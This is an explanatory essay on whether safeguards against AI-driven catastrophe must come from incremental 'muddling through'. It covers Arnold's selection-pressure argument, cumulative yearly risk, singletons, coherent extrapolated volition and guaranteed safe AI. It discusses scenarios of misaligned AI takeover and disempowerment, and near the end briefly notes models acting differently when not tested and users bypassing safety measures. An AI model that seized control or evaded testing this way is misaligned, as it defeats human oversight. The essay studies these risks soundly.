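# Can any long-term safeguard against bad AI-driven futures avoid muddling through?

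## What do "muddling through" and "long-term safeguard" mean?

Muddling through means making policy in small steps from the current situation and correcting errors as they appear, without an agreed final goal or a complete plan. A long-term safeguard is an institution, agreement or technical system that keeps the risk of an irreversible bad outcome low for as long as the danger lasts. Some people who think about the long-run effects of AI hold that only a close-to-perfect safeguard designed in advance, with what it must do and how it will do it settled before the danger arrives, can keep advanced AI from leading to a permanently bad future. Others hold that a safeguard of that quality can only come out of small, imperfect steps that people correct along the way, and that trying to design it now would do harm.

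Most of the argument concerns superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds the best humans in all or nearly all cognitive work. In *Keep the Future Human*, the physicist Anthony Aguirre (2023) describes systems that could operate hundreds of times faster than people and combine into groups able to supplant companies, nations or civilisation as a whole. Alignment means making an AI system's aims and conduct match what its designers or users intend. Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it. A slower takeoff leaves more time for trial and correction.

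Raymond Arnold writes on LessWrong, an online forum about reasoning and AI risk. His autumn 2025 post *Nice-ish, smooth takeoff probably kills us in a few decades* prompted an unusually clear version of the dispute, though both sides used "muddling through" loosely. The term has a more exact meaning, which comes from the study of public administration.

### Lindblom's root and branch

In *The Science of 'Muddling Through'* (1959), Charles Lindblom, an economist and political scientist at Yale, described two ways an official might work out a policy on inflation.

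In the first, the official lists and ranks every relevant value, such as full employment, reasonable business profit, protection of small savings, and prevention of a stock market crash. He works out how much of one value he would give up for a given amount of another. Then he lists all possible policies, including extreme ones such as abolishing markets or removing every public control, and uses economic theory to predict what each would do. Finally, he picks the policy that yields the most of what he values. Lindblom called this the root method because the analysis starts again from the foundations each time.

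In the second, the official takes a fairly simple aim, keeping prices level, and perhaps one or two others such as employment. He knowingly ignores most other values for the time being. He thinks of a handful of policies, most of them familiar from past controversies. No theory is precise enough for him to predict how they compare, so he relies on what happened when governments took similar small steps before. One policy offers steadier prices with some risk of unemployment, and another offers less steady prices with less of that risk. When he chooses between them, he decides what he values and what to do at the same time. He expects to get only part of what he wanted and to repeat the process as conditions change. This is the branch method, or "successive limited comparisons". Texas Politics' *Theory and Reality in Public Policy Formation* explains the image as the official looking at two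 nearby branches and leaving the rest of the tree alone.

The methods also differ in what counts as a good policy. According to *Muddling Through*, a set of University of Utah course notes, a good policy under the root method is one that the analyst can show to be the best means to the desired ends, while under the branch method it is typically one that different analysts agree on without agreeing on what it is for. Lindblom's example was a bill to extend old-age insurance in the United States. Liberals wanted a stronger welfare system, conservatives wanted to take the pressure off private firms to provide pensions, and both could vote for it. This matters a good deal for AI because people are much further from agreeing on a final goal for civilisation than on, say, whether somebody should test a powerful model before its release.

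Lindblom's "muddling through", or branch method, requires officials to compare options, take a step and learn from the result, over and over. This makes it more demanding than drift, in which an official does none of these things. Lindblom called it a method or system for which administrators had no need to apologise, and hoped that becoming conscious of it would help them practise it more skilfully. The University of Utah notes recommend building measures of success and review dates into every programme, and preferring steps that leave more options open for when people understand the situation better.

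Lindblom favored small policy steps because he expected mistakes. He thought that social scientists, politicians and administrators all knew too little about society to avoid repeated errors in predicting what a policy would do. He gave several reasons why small steps limit the damage. Officials have experience of similar steps, and they do not have to make leaps that require predictions beyond anyone's knowledge. Each step also tests the forecast behind the last one, and officials can often repair a mistake fairly quickly. This last reason assumes that the mistake leaves someone able to repair it, which is usually a safe assumption for inflation policy.

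Lindblom admitted that the method has no built-in protection for all the values that matter, since the official leaves most of them out. Officials using it can also miss an excellent policy merely because nothing in the chain of past steps points towards it. He concluded that policies made this way would continue to be as foolish as they were wise, as would those made by the most sophisticated versions of the root method. But he claimed that for complex problems the branch method would often beat the alternatives, and would certainly beat a "futile attempt at superhuman comprehensiveness". He also offered a partial remedy for the neglected values. If an agency employs people with different backgrounds and interests, its offices can watch one another, and one may be chiefly concerned with a value that another ignores.

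In *Still Muddling, Not Yet Through* (1979), Lindblom distinguished several ideas that readers of his first article had run together. Taking small political steps, for example, is different from limiting one's analysis, since a government can take a drastic step after hardly any analysis. He now treated comparing a few nearby options as only the simplest kind of limited analysis. The broader ideal was to choose one's shortcuts deliberately, because he argued that all analysis of a complex problem is incomplete, and the real choice is whether it is incomplete by accident or by design. He also answered the complaint that small steps keep everything as it is, arguing that a quick series of them can change a country more than an infrequent large reform. He accepted speculative, even utopian, thinking about the distant future as a supplement to the method. On this later account, a person who muddles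 through may spend years imagining a permanent safeguard against AI, but avoids making present policy depend on having imagined it correctly.

In *Incrementalism dead yet flourishing*, the political scientist Jonathan Bendor separates Lindblom's criticism of the root method, which relies on comprehensive planning, from his recommendation to proceed by small steps instead. Bendor finds that the criticism has held up well because the evidence on the limits of individual reasoning and the effects of conflicting preferences has grown stronger since 1959. The recommendation has a mixed record. It has almost disappeared as a single coherent strategy, but its component rules of thumb are thriving in many applied fields.

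### What a safeguard has to guard against

A long-term safeguard could be a treaty that limits the training of AI models, an international inspectorate, or an AI system that reliably prevents certain acts. Whatever its form, it must last as long as the danger does. A rule that works well for ten years and then lapses while the danger continues does not qualify.

The bad outcome must also be irreversible, as extinction and lock-in are. Lock-in is a state in which people can no longer, in practice, change some feature of society, such as its values or rulers. Four kinds of bad future come up in the debate.

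The first is AI takeover, in which AI systems with unintended aims gain control over what happens. Holden Karnofsky, on his blog Cold Takes, calls the result "a world run by misaligned AI" and links it to deploying AI systems as fast as possible.

Power can also stay with humans but become concentrated in a small group. If that group commands AI that can do the work of soldiers, officials and engineers, the group no longer needs everybody else's cooperation. One commenter on Arnold's post argued that this alone would be enough for disaster, since humans with a power advantage carried out colonial conquest. Another feared that a contest between people with obedient superintelligences would favour the most vicious people. Successful alignment does not protect against this, because the AI does what its owner intends.

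Gradual disempowerment is the loss of human influence through many small transfers of work and decisions to AI, with no single moment of takeover. For example, a firm might hand its purchasing to an AI system and a ministry might hand over its drafting, and each transfer makes sense to the people who approve it. A commenter in the same discussion compared humans living with superintelligence to a dog whose family may love it but doesn't ask it whether to buy a new house. The commenter was talking about superintelligence in general, but the comparison also describes where gradual disempowerment ends.

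The fourth danger comes from selection pressure. Whatever copies itself and gathers resources fastest tends to make up a growing share of what exists. Digital minds are easy to copy and modify. If minds that care about human beings, or about anything other than growth, spread more slowly than minds that do not, the things people value could dwindle without anyone deciding to remove them.

A measure against one of these futures may make another more likely. Putting all advanced AI under a single authority would make it easier to stop a dangerous system, but it would also create the position that a would-be dictator most wants. Dispersing AI widely would make it harder for a dictator to take control, but it would also make a dangerous system harder to stop and give selection pressure more systems to act on. So a proposal that works well against AI takeover may still fail as a long-term safeguard.

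### The exchange of 2025

Arnold addressed his post to people who expect business more or less as usual, only faster, in a decentralised and messy way that turns out acceptably. He granted them several optimistic assumptions: takeoff is smooth, superintelligence is somewhat kind, researchers can run informative experiments on AI of near-human ability, and defensive systems detect and stop AIs that try to race ahead. But in his scenario nobody fully solves alignment, and he guessed that most biological humans would still die or die out within 10 to 80 years, mainly because selection pressure would wear away whatever kindness the first AIs had. He thought both the 80-year figure and the optimistic assumptions were very unrealistic.

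Arnold wrote in a section heading that there is no safe muddling through without perfect safeguards. In a footnote, he described the safeguards he had in mind as comparable in power to coherent extrapolated volition, a proposal for an AI that would act on what humanity would want if people knew more and thought better. He wrote that he had seen no vision of avoiding a bad future, for any length of time, without some process that was "pretty godlike".

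A commenter agreed with him but added that he hadn't seen a plausible vision of avoiding a bad future that did involve such a process, either. "I support muddling through only because I see no alternative", he wrote. He did not claim that muddling through would work, and would have found it hard to call a good outcome even likely. But he argued that trying to plan for a future nobody can yet foresee tends to make things worse, much as it would have for someone in 1712 trying to plan the consequences of the steam engine. He was also afraid of who would hold a godlike power if people began to assemble it today.

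Arnold's reply conceded more than his heading suggests. In an earlier draft he had written that there is no safe muddling through, but he changed this because it was false. People might well muddle their way into finding longer-term safeguards. He added that he had no plan for getting such safeguards that did not look like muddling through in some sense. But he still thought some reasoning ahead was possible. Nobody in the early industrial revolution could have planned a safe route through it, but anyone who saw the first steam train and didn't expect enormous change would have been completely wrong.

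After that exchange, Arnold and the commenter were closer than their opening positions suggest. Neither had a design for the safeguard, and both expected that reaching one, if that was possible, would involve trial and error. But Arnold thought the trial and error had to produce an extremely strong safeguard before AIs with too little concern for people controlled the solar system. The commenter doubted that anyone should be aiming for one yet.

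Another possibility raised in the same discussion was that superintelligent AIs might foresee the effects of selection pressure and agree among themselves to prevent them. Arnold counted this as a genuine solution, provided that the AIs that still cared about anything worthwhile were dominant at the time. He also sketched a plan with no controlling power, which was to send digital copies of human minds to every star before competitors could get there. He disliked it because it could still lead to a destructive war, and because some of the travellers might do terrible things to minds in their power. Another commenter described people who expect never to have a proof or "solution" for alignment but think the AIs will turn out aligned anyway. Arnold replied that his post was not aimed at them, and it does not argue against their view.

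These are informal arguments between people thinking aloud, and Arnold said he was very uncertain about his own model. They are useful because they show where people disagree.

### How a safeguard comes about, and whether it can change

Some of the confusion in the dispute comes from treating two questions as one. The first is whether somebody designed the safeguard in advance or it emerged from a series of steps that nobody had planned as a whole. The second is whether the safeguard is fixed once it exists or people can keep correcting it. Answering one question doesn't settle the other, and law has a familiar example of each of the four combinations.

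| | Fixed once in place | Open to correction |
|---|---|---|
| **Designed in advance** | The "eternity clause" in Germany's Basic Law of 1949, which puts principles such as human dignity and democracy beyond the reach of any amendment | The United States Constitution of 1787, which contains a procedure for its own amendment |
| **Emerged step by step** | The ban on slavery in international law, which grew out of more than a century of statutes and treaties and which no treaty may now override | Habeas corpus in England, a medieval court order that judges and Parliament reworked over centuries into a protection against unlawful imprisonment |

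In law, "fixed" is always a matter of degree. Germans could still replace the whole Basic Law, including its eternity clause, with a new constitution. A safeguard enforced by a superintelligence might be fixed in a much stricter sense, and the commenter's fears included a centralised, authoritarian future with no escape.

"Perfect" and "fixed" are also separate properties. A safeguard might come close to perfect because it detects and repairs its own errors, while a fixed safeguard would keep any flaw it had. Arnold seems to want some of both. His safeguard has to hold its power permanently against anything that would overrun the rest, but it also needs the judgement to allow complex and interesting developments that nobody has thought of yet. The first requirement belongs in the left-hand column of the table, and the second is hard to meet without the right-hand column. His concession about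 muddling through concerns only the rows.

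## Why might imperfect safeguards not be enough in the long run?

Even a good safeguard may fail if it has to work for long enough, because a small risk that recurs every year adds up, whatever the danger is. Arnold's argument about selection pressure also gives a reason to expect that the risk will grow after a gentle takeoff unless somebody stops it.

### How yearly risks add up

Yearly risk is the probability that an irreversible catastrophe happens in a given year, provided none has happened before. Write p₀ for the risk in the first year, p₁ for the risk in the next, and so on. The chance of getting through the first year is 1 − p₀, and the chance of getting through T years is a product with one factor for each year:

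survival for T years = (1 − p₀) × (1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂) × … × (1 − p_{T−1})

The product is exact even if one year's danger depends on the last, because each yearly risk is calculated given survival up to that point.

Suppose a safeguard holds the yearly risk at 1%. Each year multiplies the chance of survival by 0.99, which leaves 37% after a century and about 1 in 8,500 after 900 years.

Suppose people keep improving a safeguard, so that the risk of catastrophe in year t is 1/(100 + t). The risk starts at 1% and falls to 0.5% after a century and 0.1% after 900 years. The chance of avoiding catastrophe for T years is the product 99/100 × 100/101 × 101/102 and so on. Each denominator cancels the next numerator, which leaves 99/(99 + T). That is about 50% after 100 years and 10% after 900, and it approaches zero as T grows, so catastrophe eventually happens with probability 1 even though the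 risk falls every year.

Finally, suppose the risk starts twice as high, at 2%, but falls smoothly, halving every ten years. Most of the danger then lies in the first few decades, and the chance of survival levels off at about 74%.

These cases differ in the sum of their yearly risks. A constant 1% adds up without limit, and so does 1/100 + 1/101 + 1/102 and so on, although much more slowly. The risk that halves every ten years adds up to only 0.30. As long as no single year brings certain disaster, the chance of surviving forever is above zero exactly when this sum is finite. When a yearly risk p is small, 1 − p is very close to e^(−p), so the chance of survival is roughly e raised to minus the sum, and it goes to zero if the sum grows without limit.

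So a safeguard may be imperfect every year, provided it improves fast enough. If the 2% annual risk took 50 years to halve, the chance of surviving for ever would be 23%, and if it took 100 years, the chance would be about 5%.

The danger may not last forever, but yearly risks still add up over a limited period. For a 90% chance of getting through 1,000 years, they can total only about 0.105, an average of roughly 1 in 9,500 a year.

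It's hard to say what the real figures are. A common pessimistic estimate of 20% per century works out at about 0.22% a year if the risk is constant. Turning forecasts into yearly risks is harder when forecasters expect the danger to end. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) estimates a yearly "peril rate" from a forecasting tournament's predictions of major pandemics by 2030, 2050 and 2100. Its extreme example is a forecaster who thinks a pandemic is certain in every year that present conditions last, but gives those conditions a 90% chance of ending each year. Spreading that forecaster's prediction for 2100 evenly over the intervening years would greatly underestimate the danger now.

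The same multiplication applies across different threats. *Universal Doomsday* (2013) considers a civilisation that faces several independent threats and knows nothing about its odds against any of them. If it treats every survival rate between 0 and 1 as equally likely, its chance of surviving each threat is one half, and its chance of surviving four is 1 in 16. The one-half figure only reflects ignorance, and the bad futures in the AI debate aren't independent, since a measure against one can make another more likely. But in this calculation, a safeguard against a single threat leaves the chances of surviving the others unchanged.

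### Will the risk fall far enough?

Many people who think the risk is high today expect it to drop later. The astronomer Carl Sagan described a "time of perils" that begins when a civilisation acquires the means to destroy itself and ends when it learns to manage them. David Thorstad, a philosopher at Vanderbilt University, examined this expectation in *High risk, low reward* (2023).

Thorstad started with a constant risk per century. If that risk is 20%, humanity can expect to survive about four more centuries. If a safeguard cut the risk by nine tenths in this and every later century, the expected number would rise to 49, which is much longer but still finite.

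In Thorstad's model of the time of perils, existential risk stays at 20% per century for a while and then drops to a much lower level. The chance of reaching the safe period is 64% if the perils last two centuries, 11% if they last ten, and about 1 in 70,000 if they last fifty. Thorstad compared someone who has a 20% chance of dying on each day of a weekend with someone who faces the same chance every day for a year. The first person has good reason to spend a lot on surviving until Monday, while the second will almost certainly die whatever they do. Thorstad was mainly asking how valuable it is to reduce existential risk, and he argued that the highest estimates require a short time of perils followed by very low risk.

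He then looked at three reasons for expecting such a drop, and found all of them inconclusive.

One reason risk might fall is that humanity may grow wiser. Thorstad found this short on detail, and he tried to quantify one form of it. If nations united, each would care about the whole world's safety rather than only its own. But several nations already contain at least 5% of the world's population, so unity would make the stakes at most twenty times larger for them. He thought risk would have to fall by orders of magnitude more than that.

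Risk might also fall because richer societies can afford more safety. Leopold Aschenbrenner built an economic model in which risk rises with consumption and falls with spending on safety. As people get richer, extra consumption matters less to them and survival matters more, so they move workers and research into safety. Under some conditions, this reduces risk exponentially. Thorstad called this one of the best arguments, but objected that the worst risks come from new technology rather than consumption. Safety research can also create dangers. Technology that deflects asteroids away from Earth, for example, could also deflect them towards it. The model also assumes that society divides its resources in the best possible way, whereas each country would prefer to let others pay for global safety.

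The last reason is that people may settle other planets. This would help against asteroids and supervolcanoes, but Toby Ord, a philosopher whose estimates Thorstad used, puts the risk from all natural causes over the next century at 1 in 10,000 and the total risk at 1 in 6. Thorstad doubted that a few colonists on Mars would be safe from a superintelligence that controlled the Earth.

In a footnote, Thorstad set aside an important possibility, that AI itself could end the time of perils, for example by putting civilisation under a single entity capable of managing the risks. An earlier version of the work, *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils* (2022), makes the same exception. His doubts therefore count against the hope that ordinary progress will make the world permanently safe, but they neither count against nor support the kind of safeguard Arnold has in mind.

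Commenters on *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils* thought the assumption of constant risk was too gloomy. One argued that a larger population should be harder to wipe out, and that engineers routinely cut failure rates by enormous factors in aircraft and computers. Another pointed out that long survival would be unlikely if the risk were high, so survival is evidence that the risk was lower than people feared. Suppose the yearly risk is equally likely to be 1% for ever or zero for ever. Today's best estimate is then 0.5%. After a century without a catastrophe, it falls to about 0.27%, and the estimated chance of surviving for ever rises from 50% to about 73%, even though nobody has made the world safer. Part of an apparent improvement in safety may therefore be the luck of having lived in a low-risk world all along.

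Thorstad replied that, in most models, long-run survival needs a risk that keeps falling exponentially or faster. This is stricter than the mathematics requires. A yearly risk of 100/(100 + t)² starts at 1% and in the long run falls more slowly than any exponential, but its sum is finite, which leaves about a 37% chance of surviving forever. Still, he was right that a steady decline isn't enough, as the example of 1/(100 + t) shows.

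The commenter who hoped for safety in numbers made an exception for a world where one person who wants to destroy everything can do it. In that world, a larger population makes catastrophe more likely, and only very strong coordination can help. Arnold's argument describes roughly this kind of world, except that nobody in it needs to want destruction.

### Selection after a gentle takeoff

Arnold's argument has four premises, and they aren't equally secure.

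**Digital minds are easy to copy and modify.** This claim is the most certain of the four, since anyone with an AI model's files can already copy the model. A human couple can have about one child a year, and the child needs more than a decade to mature, whereas a copied mind is ready for work at once.

**Some lineages of minds are "grabby".** Arnold uses the word for minds that decide to spread rapidly and take resources as they go. His argument holds even if there is only one such lineage. Suppose that one mind in a million belongs to a lineage that gains 1% on all the others with each round of copying. It would equal all the others combined in number after about 1,390 rounds. At 25 years per human generation, that would take almost 35,000 years, but at one round of copying a day it would take less than four.

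**Free resources run out.** As long as there is plenty of unclaimed matter and energy in the solar system, grabby minds can expand without taking anything from anyone else. Eventually they and their competitors will use it up, and the rest of the universe will be taken or contested. Expansion into space can only postpone this, because a population that doubles at regular intervals outgrows any territory that expands at a limited speed.

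Arnold's scenario has many powers, none of which can make the others stop. The argument depends heavily on this premise, because a dominant coalition could limit copying or protect weaker minds. Arnold mostly assumes the premise, taking it as given that a globally controlled takeoff is not politically achievable.

If all four premises hold, minds that spend resources on anything other than expansion steadily lose ground. A gentle takeoff doesn't prevent this, because even if it ensures that the first generation of AIs is kind, every later generation has to be kind as well.

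Arnold used the computer game Factorio to explain how hard kindness can be even for someone who means well. The player is stranded on a planet and has to build factories to make a rocket and go home. Arnold tried not to harm the native creatures. When the only oil he could find lay in the middle of one of their colonies, he spent a long time looking for another field. Later the creatures kept attacking one of his mines, and he noticed how much easier everything would be if their small camp weren't there. He never destroyed it, but he came away with some sympathy for the people who ran empires. This is weak evidence about AI, and Arnold acknowledged that he was talking about a game. He also thought that an AI able to modify itself could remove the temptation. One commenter was more hopeful, suggesting that the end of colonial rule might show moral reflection overcoming the urge to take things.

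The estimate of 10 to 80 years comes from the speed of digital minds. Arnold expects events near the limits of intelligence to happen hundreds or thousands of times faster than they do now, so a few decades would contain thousands of years' worth of cultural change and many generations of minds. Ordinary humans would live through all of it within a normal lifespan. Arnold didn't calculate the figure, and it depends on how quickly minds multiply, how large an advantage the grabby ones have and how long the free resources last.

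From this Arnold concludes that a safeguard must be powerful enough to stop every dangerous lineage, wherever and whenever one appears. It must also be wise enough to let through some things that look strange or even a little grabby to people today. And it must come early, because he thinks that if the minds that still care about something other than growth wait even a year, the minds in charge may already have stopped caring.

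### Bostrom's and Hanson's earlier versions

Arnold credits the economist Robin Hanson with much of this reasoning. The philosopher Nick Bostrom had worked out a similar argument in more detail in *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004). Bostrom wanted to undermine the comfortable belief that because evolution has produced minds and culture, it will keep producing good things. He said there was no strong reason to assume either that it would go well or that it would go badly.

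One of his scenarios begins with uploads, which are copies of human minds that run on computers. To stay competitive, they buy skills they used to have themselves. An upload might rent a module for arithmetic, then one for language, and finally one that makes its personal decisions. More efficient competitors gradually replace the uploads who prefer to do these things for themselves. The result could be a very wealthy, technologically advanced society in which nobody is conscious. In the other scenario, the workers remain conscious, but the fittest are those who do repetitive work without a break, so humour, love, games and friendship disappear.

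Bostrom argued that people still have plenty of time for such things, after billions of years of evolution, because humans are in an "evolutionary disequilibrium". Human desires formed in a world without contraception or welfare states, and selection hasn't had time to adjust them. For example, a man who wanted as many descendants as possible would donate to sperm banks at every opportunity, and hardly anyone does. Bostrom also doubted that art and play would survive as displays of fitness, like a peacock's tail, because minds that reproduce by copying don't need to attract mates, and an auditor could check their abilities with fewer resources than a display would take.

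Hanson's essay *This is the Dream Time* makes the same point in terms of income. Living standards have risen recently because wealth has grown faster than population. But that growth can't continue indefinitely, because even if income only doubled every century, in a million years it would grow by a factor of about 10^3000, and the galaxy has only about 10^70 atoms. Some groups, such as the Hutterites, already have far more children than their neighbours. Hanson wrote that unless strong central controls prevent it, such groups will eventually outgrow the economy and bring most of our descendants close to subsistence. He sees the present as a brief "dreamtime" in which people can hold beliefs and values that don't help them survive.

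Bostrom saw only two ways to avoid his bad scenarios. Either nobody ever creates minds that maximise their own spread, or society changes conditions so that minds with worthwhile lives do well. For instance, a tax on outsourcing could pay for a subsidy to conscious minds. But a country that did this alone would be less productive than its rivals, and selection would then act on countries. He concluded that only a singleton could control evolution. A singleton is a single decision-making order at the highest level that can prevent threats to its own existence and enforce basic rules everywhere. He also warned that a singleton might turn out to be a permanent oppressive regime, and he left open what people should do about it now.

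### Could something else stop selection?

Arnold accepts an agreement among AIs as a solution, but it would have to come in time. A commenter he quoted would be moderately surprised if superintelligences never learned to coordinate well enough, since wasting the universe's resources on competition would be foolish. But the commenter worried about how much selection would take place first. A very slight concern for humans is the sort of trait that competition could remove before the AIs reached an agreement.

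The earlier example suggests there may be more time than this implies. A grabby lineage that starts at one in a million and equals the rest of the population in under four years still makes up only about one in a thousand after nearly two years. For most of that period, minds outside the lineage are the overwhelming majority and could stop it if they noticed and agreed. But this assumes that the majority itself doesn't change in the meantime.

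Bostrom imagined that a singleton could also emerge from a war over resources. The sides wouldn't necessarily divide neatly into minds that care and minds that don't. Coalitions would bargain for allies, and advanced minds might be able to prove that their commitments were permanent. Some of those with worthwhile lives could then end up on the winning side with their safety guaranteed. He considered this route destructive and dangerous.

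Copying could also help, because digital minds can make sure their copies are exact. Bostrom took this idea seriously. Error-correcting codes could make accidental changes extremely rare, and an upload could compare each copy with the original before running it. But minds also change by learning, gaining new abilities and combining parts in new ways. To rule out all such changes, a society might have to forbid experiment altogether. Bostrom suggested that, as a milder precaution, a mind could give trusted friends the power to reverse changes it would not have approved of beforehand.

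His stronger objection was that exact copying preserves every kind of mind, including the grabby kind, and some people alive today would gladly make many copies of themselves. Selection can work on the differences that already exist. So exact copying can't replace an agreement, although it might keep the caring majority from changing while they negotiate one.

Another commenter on Arnold's post observed that if a region of space could be made unconquerable, the losers of the competition would lose the rest of the universe but would not die out. The commenter didn't see how such a defence could work, and Arnold doubts that any defence could hold against an opponent with the resources of whole galaxies. Even if it held, Bostrom would call the outcome a disaster, because the fast-spreading minds would use up resources that could have supported better lives. Readers who care mainly about whether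 humanity survives will find it much less disastrous. A perfect defence would also weaken Bostrom's case for a singleton, since the region could survive even if it were less productive than its neighbours, though its inhabitants would still have to control selection among themselves.

Hanson largely agrees with the forecast but doesn't share the dismay. He wrote that our distant descendants, though poor, would be "basically happy". As Arnold remembers their arguments, Hanson responds to the fear of mindless successors by asking whether his opponents are against anything ever changing. He also points out how much power it would take to prevent such change everywhere, and Arnold agrees on that point. The disagreement is partly about values, which no model of selection can settle, and partly about facts, since the descendants can't be happy if they aren't conscious, as in Bostrom's first scenario.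 Fifteen years later, in *Dreamtime drift*, Hanson admitted that he hadn't thought much about how hard and painful a return to strong selection might be.

Yearly risks would add up even for a singleton. To enforce its laws across a galaxy for millions of years, Bostrom suggested sending out only colonists who want to obey its basic laws, and checking each new generation more strictly as technology improves, so that the probability of defection approaches zero. But a risk of 1/(100 + t) in year t also approaches zero, and nothing survives it forever, because the yearly risks add up to infinity. The checks would have to improve fast enough to keep the sum finite while the number of colonies grew. If that number doubled every century, the risk per colony would have to fall by more than half every century just for the total risk to go down.

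## Could a permanent safeguard be specified before it is needed?

Arnold had no design for the strong and wise safeguard he wanted, but other writers have made more specific proposals. One deals mainly with wisdom and would have an AI work out what humanity would want on reflection, then act on that. Another deals with strength by putting a single authority over the whole world. Under a more recent proposal, nobody would deploy a powerful AI without mathematical evidence that it will stay within agreed limits.

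### Coherent extrapolated volition

In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Eliezer Yudkowsky (2004) describes a man called Fred who has to choose between two boxes, one of which contains a diamond. Fred wants the diamond and asks for box A because he guesses that it's there, but it's in box B. A helper who gives him box A has done what he asked without giving him what he wanted. Yudkowsky called what Fred really wanted his "volition", and proposed that the first superintelligence should work out the volition of humanity as a whole and act on it.

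The AI would begin by modeling each person's mind in as much detail as it needed. It would then predict how that person's wishes would change if the person knew more, as Fred's would if he could see into the boxes. It would also predict how they would change if the person thought longer and better. For example, someone who plans to fetch a banana with an elaborate system of ropes might find a simpler way after another week's thought.

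The AI would also predict what people would want if they were more like the people they wish they were. Suppose Fred wants to kill Steve out of hatred, but also believes that hatred is never a reason to kill and hopes to grow out of it. The AI would predict that a Fred with less hatred would be horrified by the plan, so it would not count the murder as part of his volition. Finally, the AI would predict how people's views would develop through contact with one another, because nobody forms their values alone.

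"Coherent" means that the AI acts where these extrapolated wishes agree. Strength and clarity count as well as numbers, so a weak, confused preference held by 60% of people might lose to a strong, clear one held by 10%. Yudkowsky also wanted the AI to track how reliable its predictions were. He used "spread" for unpredictability, "muddle" for self-contradiction, and "distance" for how hard it would be to explain an extrapolated wish to the person as they are today.

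Preventing something would take less agreement than bringing something about. Suppose people's distant future selves would probably place enormous value on cheesecake, for reasons nobody alive today could follow. Yudkowsky thought this was a poor reason to fill people's lives with cheesecake now, but a good reason to stop anyone from destroying existing cheesecakes. The lower requirement for prevention is the most promising part of the idea for a safeguard, because people are much more likely to agree that humanity should not die out than on what it should do with the next million years. But within two days of writing the essay, he stopped treating these rules about agreement as an essential part of the starting design, because he worried that requiring wide agreement would make the programmers' first version too hard to replace.

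The proposal leaves some large choices open, and the programmers have to make the opening move on each of them.

To settle whose wishes count, Yudkowsky would start with everyone now alive and let them decide whether to include others, such as chimpanzees. He preferred a collective procedure to giving each person a separate wish, because humanity could collectively choose a world of separate wishes but could not go from separate wishes back to a collective choice. He admitted that "the decision to hand decisions to humanity is still a decision".

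To extrapolate what people would want, the AI needs a working definition of "knowing more" or "being a better person" before it can ask anyone to improve that definition. Yudkowsky accepted that different reasonable starting points might lead to different end points, each the best by its own standard. He didn't mind as long as people ended up somewhere good to live.

If people's wishes conflict and the predictions become too chaotic, the AI should leave the question open, call a programmer or shut itself down. Yudkowsky worried more that people would clearly agree on something terrible. For example, if 80% of humanity turned out to be selfish even after extrapolation, they might vote to exclude the other 20%. He refused to rule this out with a bill of rights because he expected that if he wrote down ten rights, he would get at least three wrong.

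He would allow an off switch. Before the AI became unstoppable, the programmers could appoint a "Last Judge" to look at the predicted outcome and answer yes or no. They could not steer the AI towards a result they liked, which he regarded as taking over the world. If the answer was no, they could try a different starting procedure, but he thought they should get at most about three attempts.

According to the LessWrong Wiki's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, the main problems are that such a system would be very hard to build and that human values may not converge. Nobody can check for convergence beforehand, because checking would require doing the extrapolation. If values don't converge, the AI can shut down without doing harm, but this leaves the world without a safeguard, which could be fatal if a less careful group is a few months behind.

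Yudkowsky's plan needs a group of programmers who build a superintelligence before anyone else does and then decline to use that power for themselves. They must also have worked out how to keep an AI's aims stable while it rewrites its own code. Yudkowsky wrote that without such a solution the designer's wishes would make no difference to the outcome. The essay describes what the AI should aim at but not how to make it pursue that aim. Even the aim is provisional, because humanity's extrapolated volition may replace the whole procedure with something else.

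### A single authority over everything

A superintelligence of this kind would be one example of a singleton. Bostrom (2005), in *What is a Singleton?*, describes other possible examples, including a democratic world republic, a world dictatorship, and a moral code whose followers favour each other strongly enough that everybody else finds it worthwhile to join. But a world government would not qualify if independent space colonies were within reach, since they could threaten it.

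These arrangements can all solve coordination problems that independent powers cannot. Two countries may both want to stop an arms race and still be unable to, because neither can trust the other to stop. A singleton could forbid the weapons and enforce the ban. Besides controlling selection, it could prevent competitors from burning up resources in a race to colonise space. If people set it up early enough, it could also prevent one state or company from using a decisive technological lead against everybody else.

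None of this requires close control of daily life. Bostrom imagined a superintelligent singleton that enforced a few background conditions, such as security. Its inhabitants would hardly notice it and could pursue quite different aims, as people do in a liberal democracy.

A singleton that goes wrong may be hard to correct. When one state among many adopts a ruinous economic system, its people can emigrate, more successful neighbours can overtake it, and reformers can point to those neighbours as a model. Foreign technology and ideas can also spread to it, or another state can intervene. A bad singleton has no neighbours, and Bostrom thought that with good enough surveillance and mind control it might also prevent any challenge from within, and so last forever.

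If ten societies each have an independent 10% chance of falling into permanent tyranny, the chance that all ten fall is 1 in 10 billion. Under a singleton with the same 10% risk, the chance that everyone falls is 1 in 10. This comparison understates the danger to the ten societies, because a tyranny may conquer its neighbours and because rivals may destroy one another in the kind of war a singleton would prevent. A singleton therefore replaces the risk of failed coordination with the risk of one uncorrected mistake, and nobody has good figures for either. As a remedy, Bostrom proposed that a good singleton maintain a variety of societies within itself. These would provide examples to learn from, but the authority at the top would still have to choose to learn from them.

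The singleton is a very incomplete design. It specifies in advance only that no rival power exists, and leaves open who decides, by what procedure and under what rules. The power it requires depends on how it comes about. A group with a decisive lead in AI might impose it, or support might build gradually as coordination failures became more obvious, or quickly after a disaster, as support for the League of Nations and the United Nations did after the world wars. Bostrom thought it more likely than not that life originating on Earth would eventually form a singleton, so for him the choice may be mainly about which singleton to have rather than whether to have one.

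### Guaranteed safe AI

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) makes a narrower and much more exact proposal, that developers of dangerous AI systems should meet the kind of standard that aircraft and nuclear power plants already have to meet. Its seventeen authors include the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell.

They argue that testing can reveal a danger but can't rule one out. OpenAI spent months evaluating ChatGPT before its release, and users got around its safety measures within a day. A system might also behave differently once it detects that it is no longer being tested. They cite bridges as a precedent for something better. About a quarter of those built in the 1870s collapsed within ten years, but a deeper theory of engineering later brought the rate below 0.4% per decade.

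A guaranteed safe system has three parts. The *world model* is a mathematical description of how the system's outputs affect its surroundings. The *safety specification* is a mathematical statement of which effects are acceptable. The *verifier* checks whether the system meets the specification in every situation that the world model allows. The result may be a proof that the system never breaks the specification, or an upper limit on the probability that it does. Both kinds of guarantee assume that the world model is accurate.

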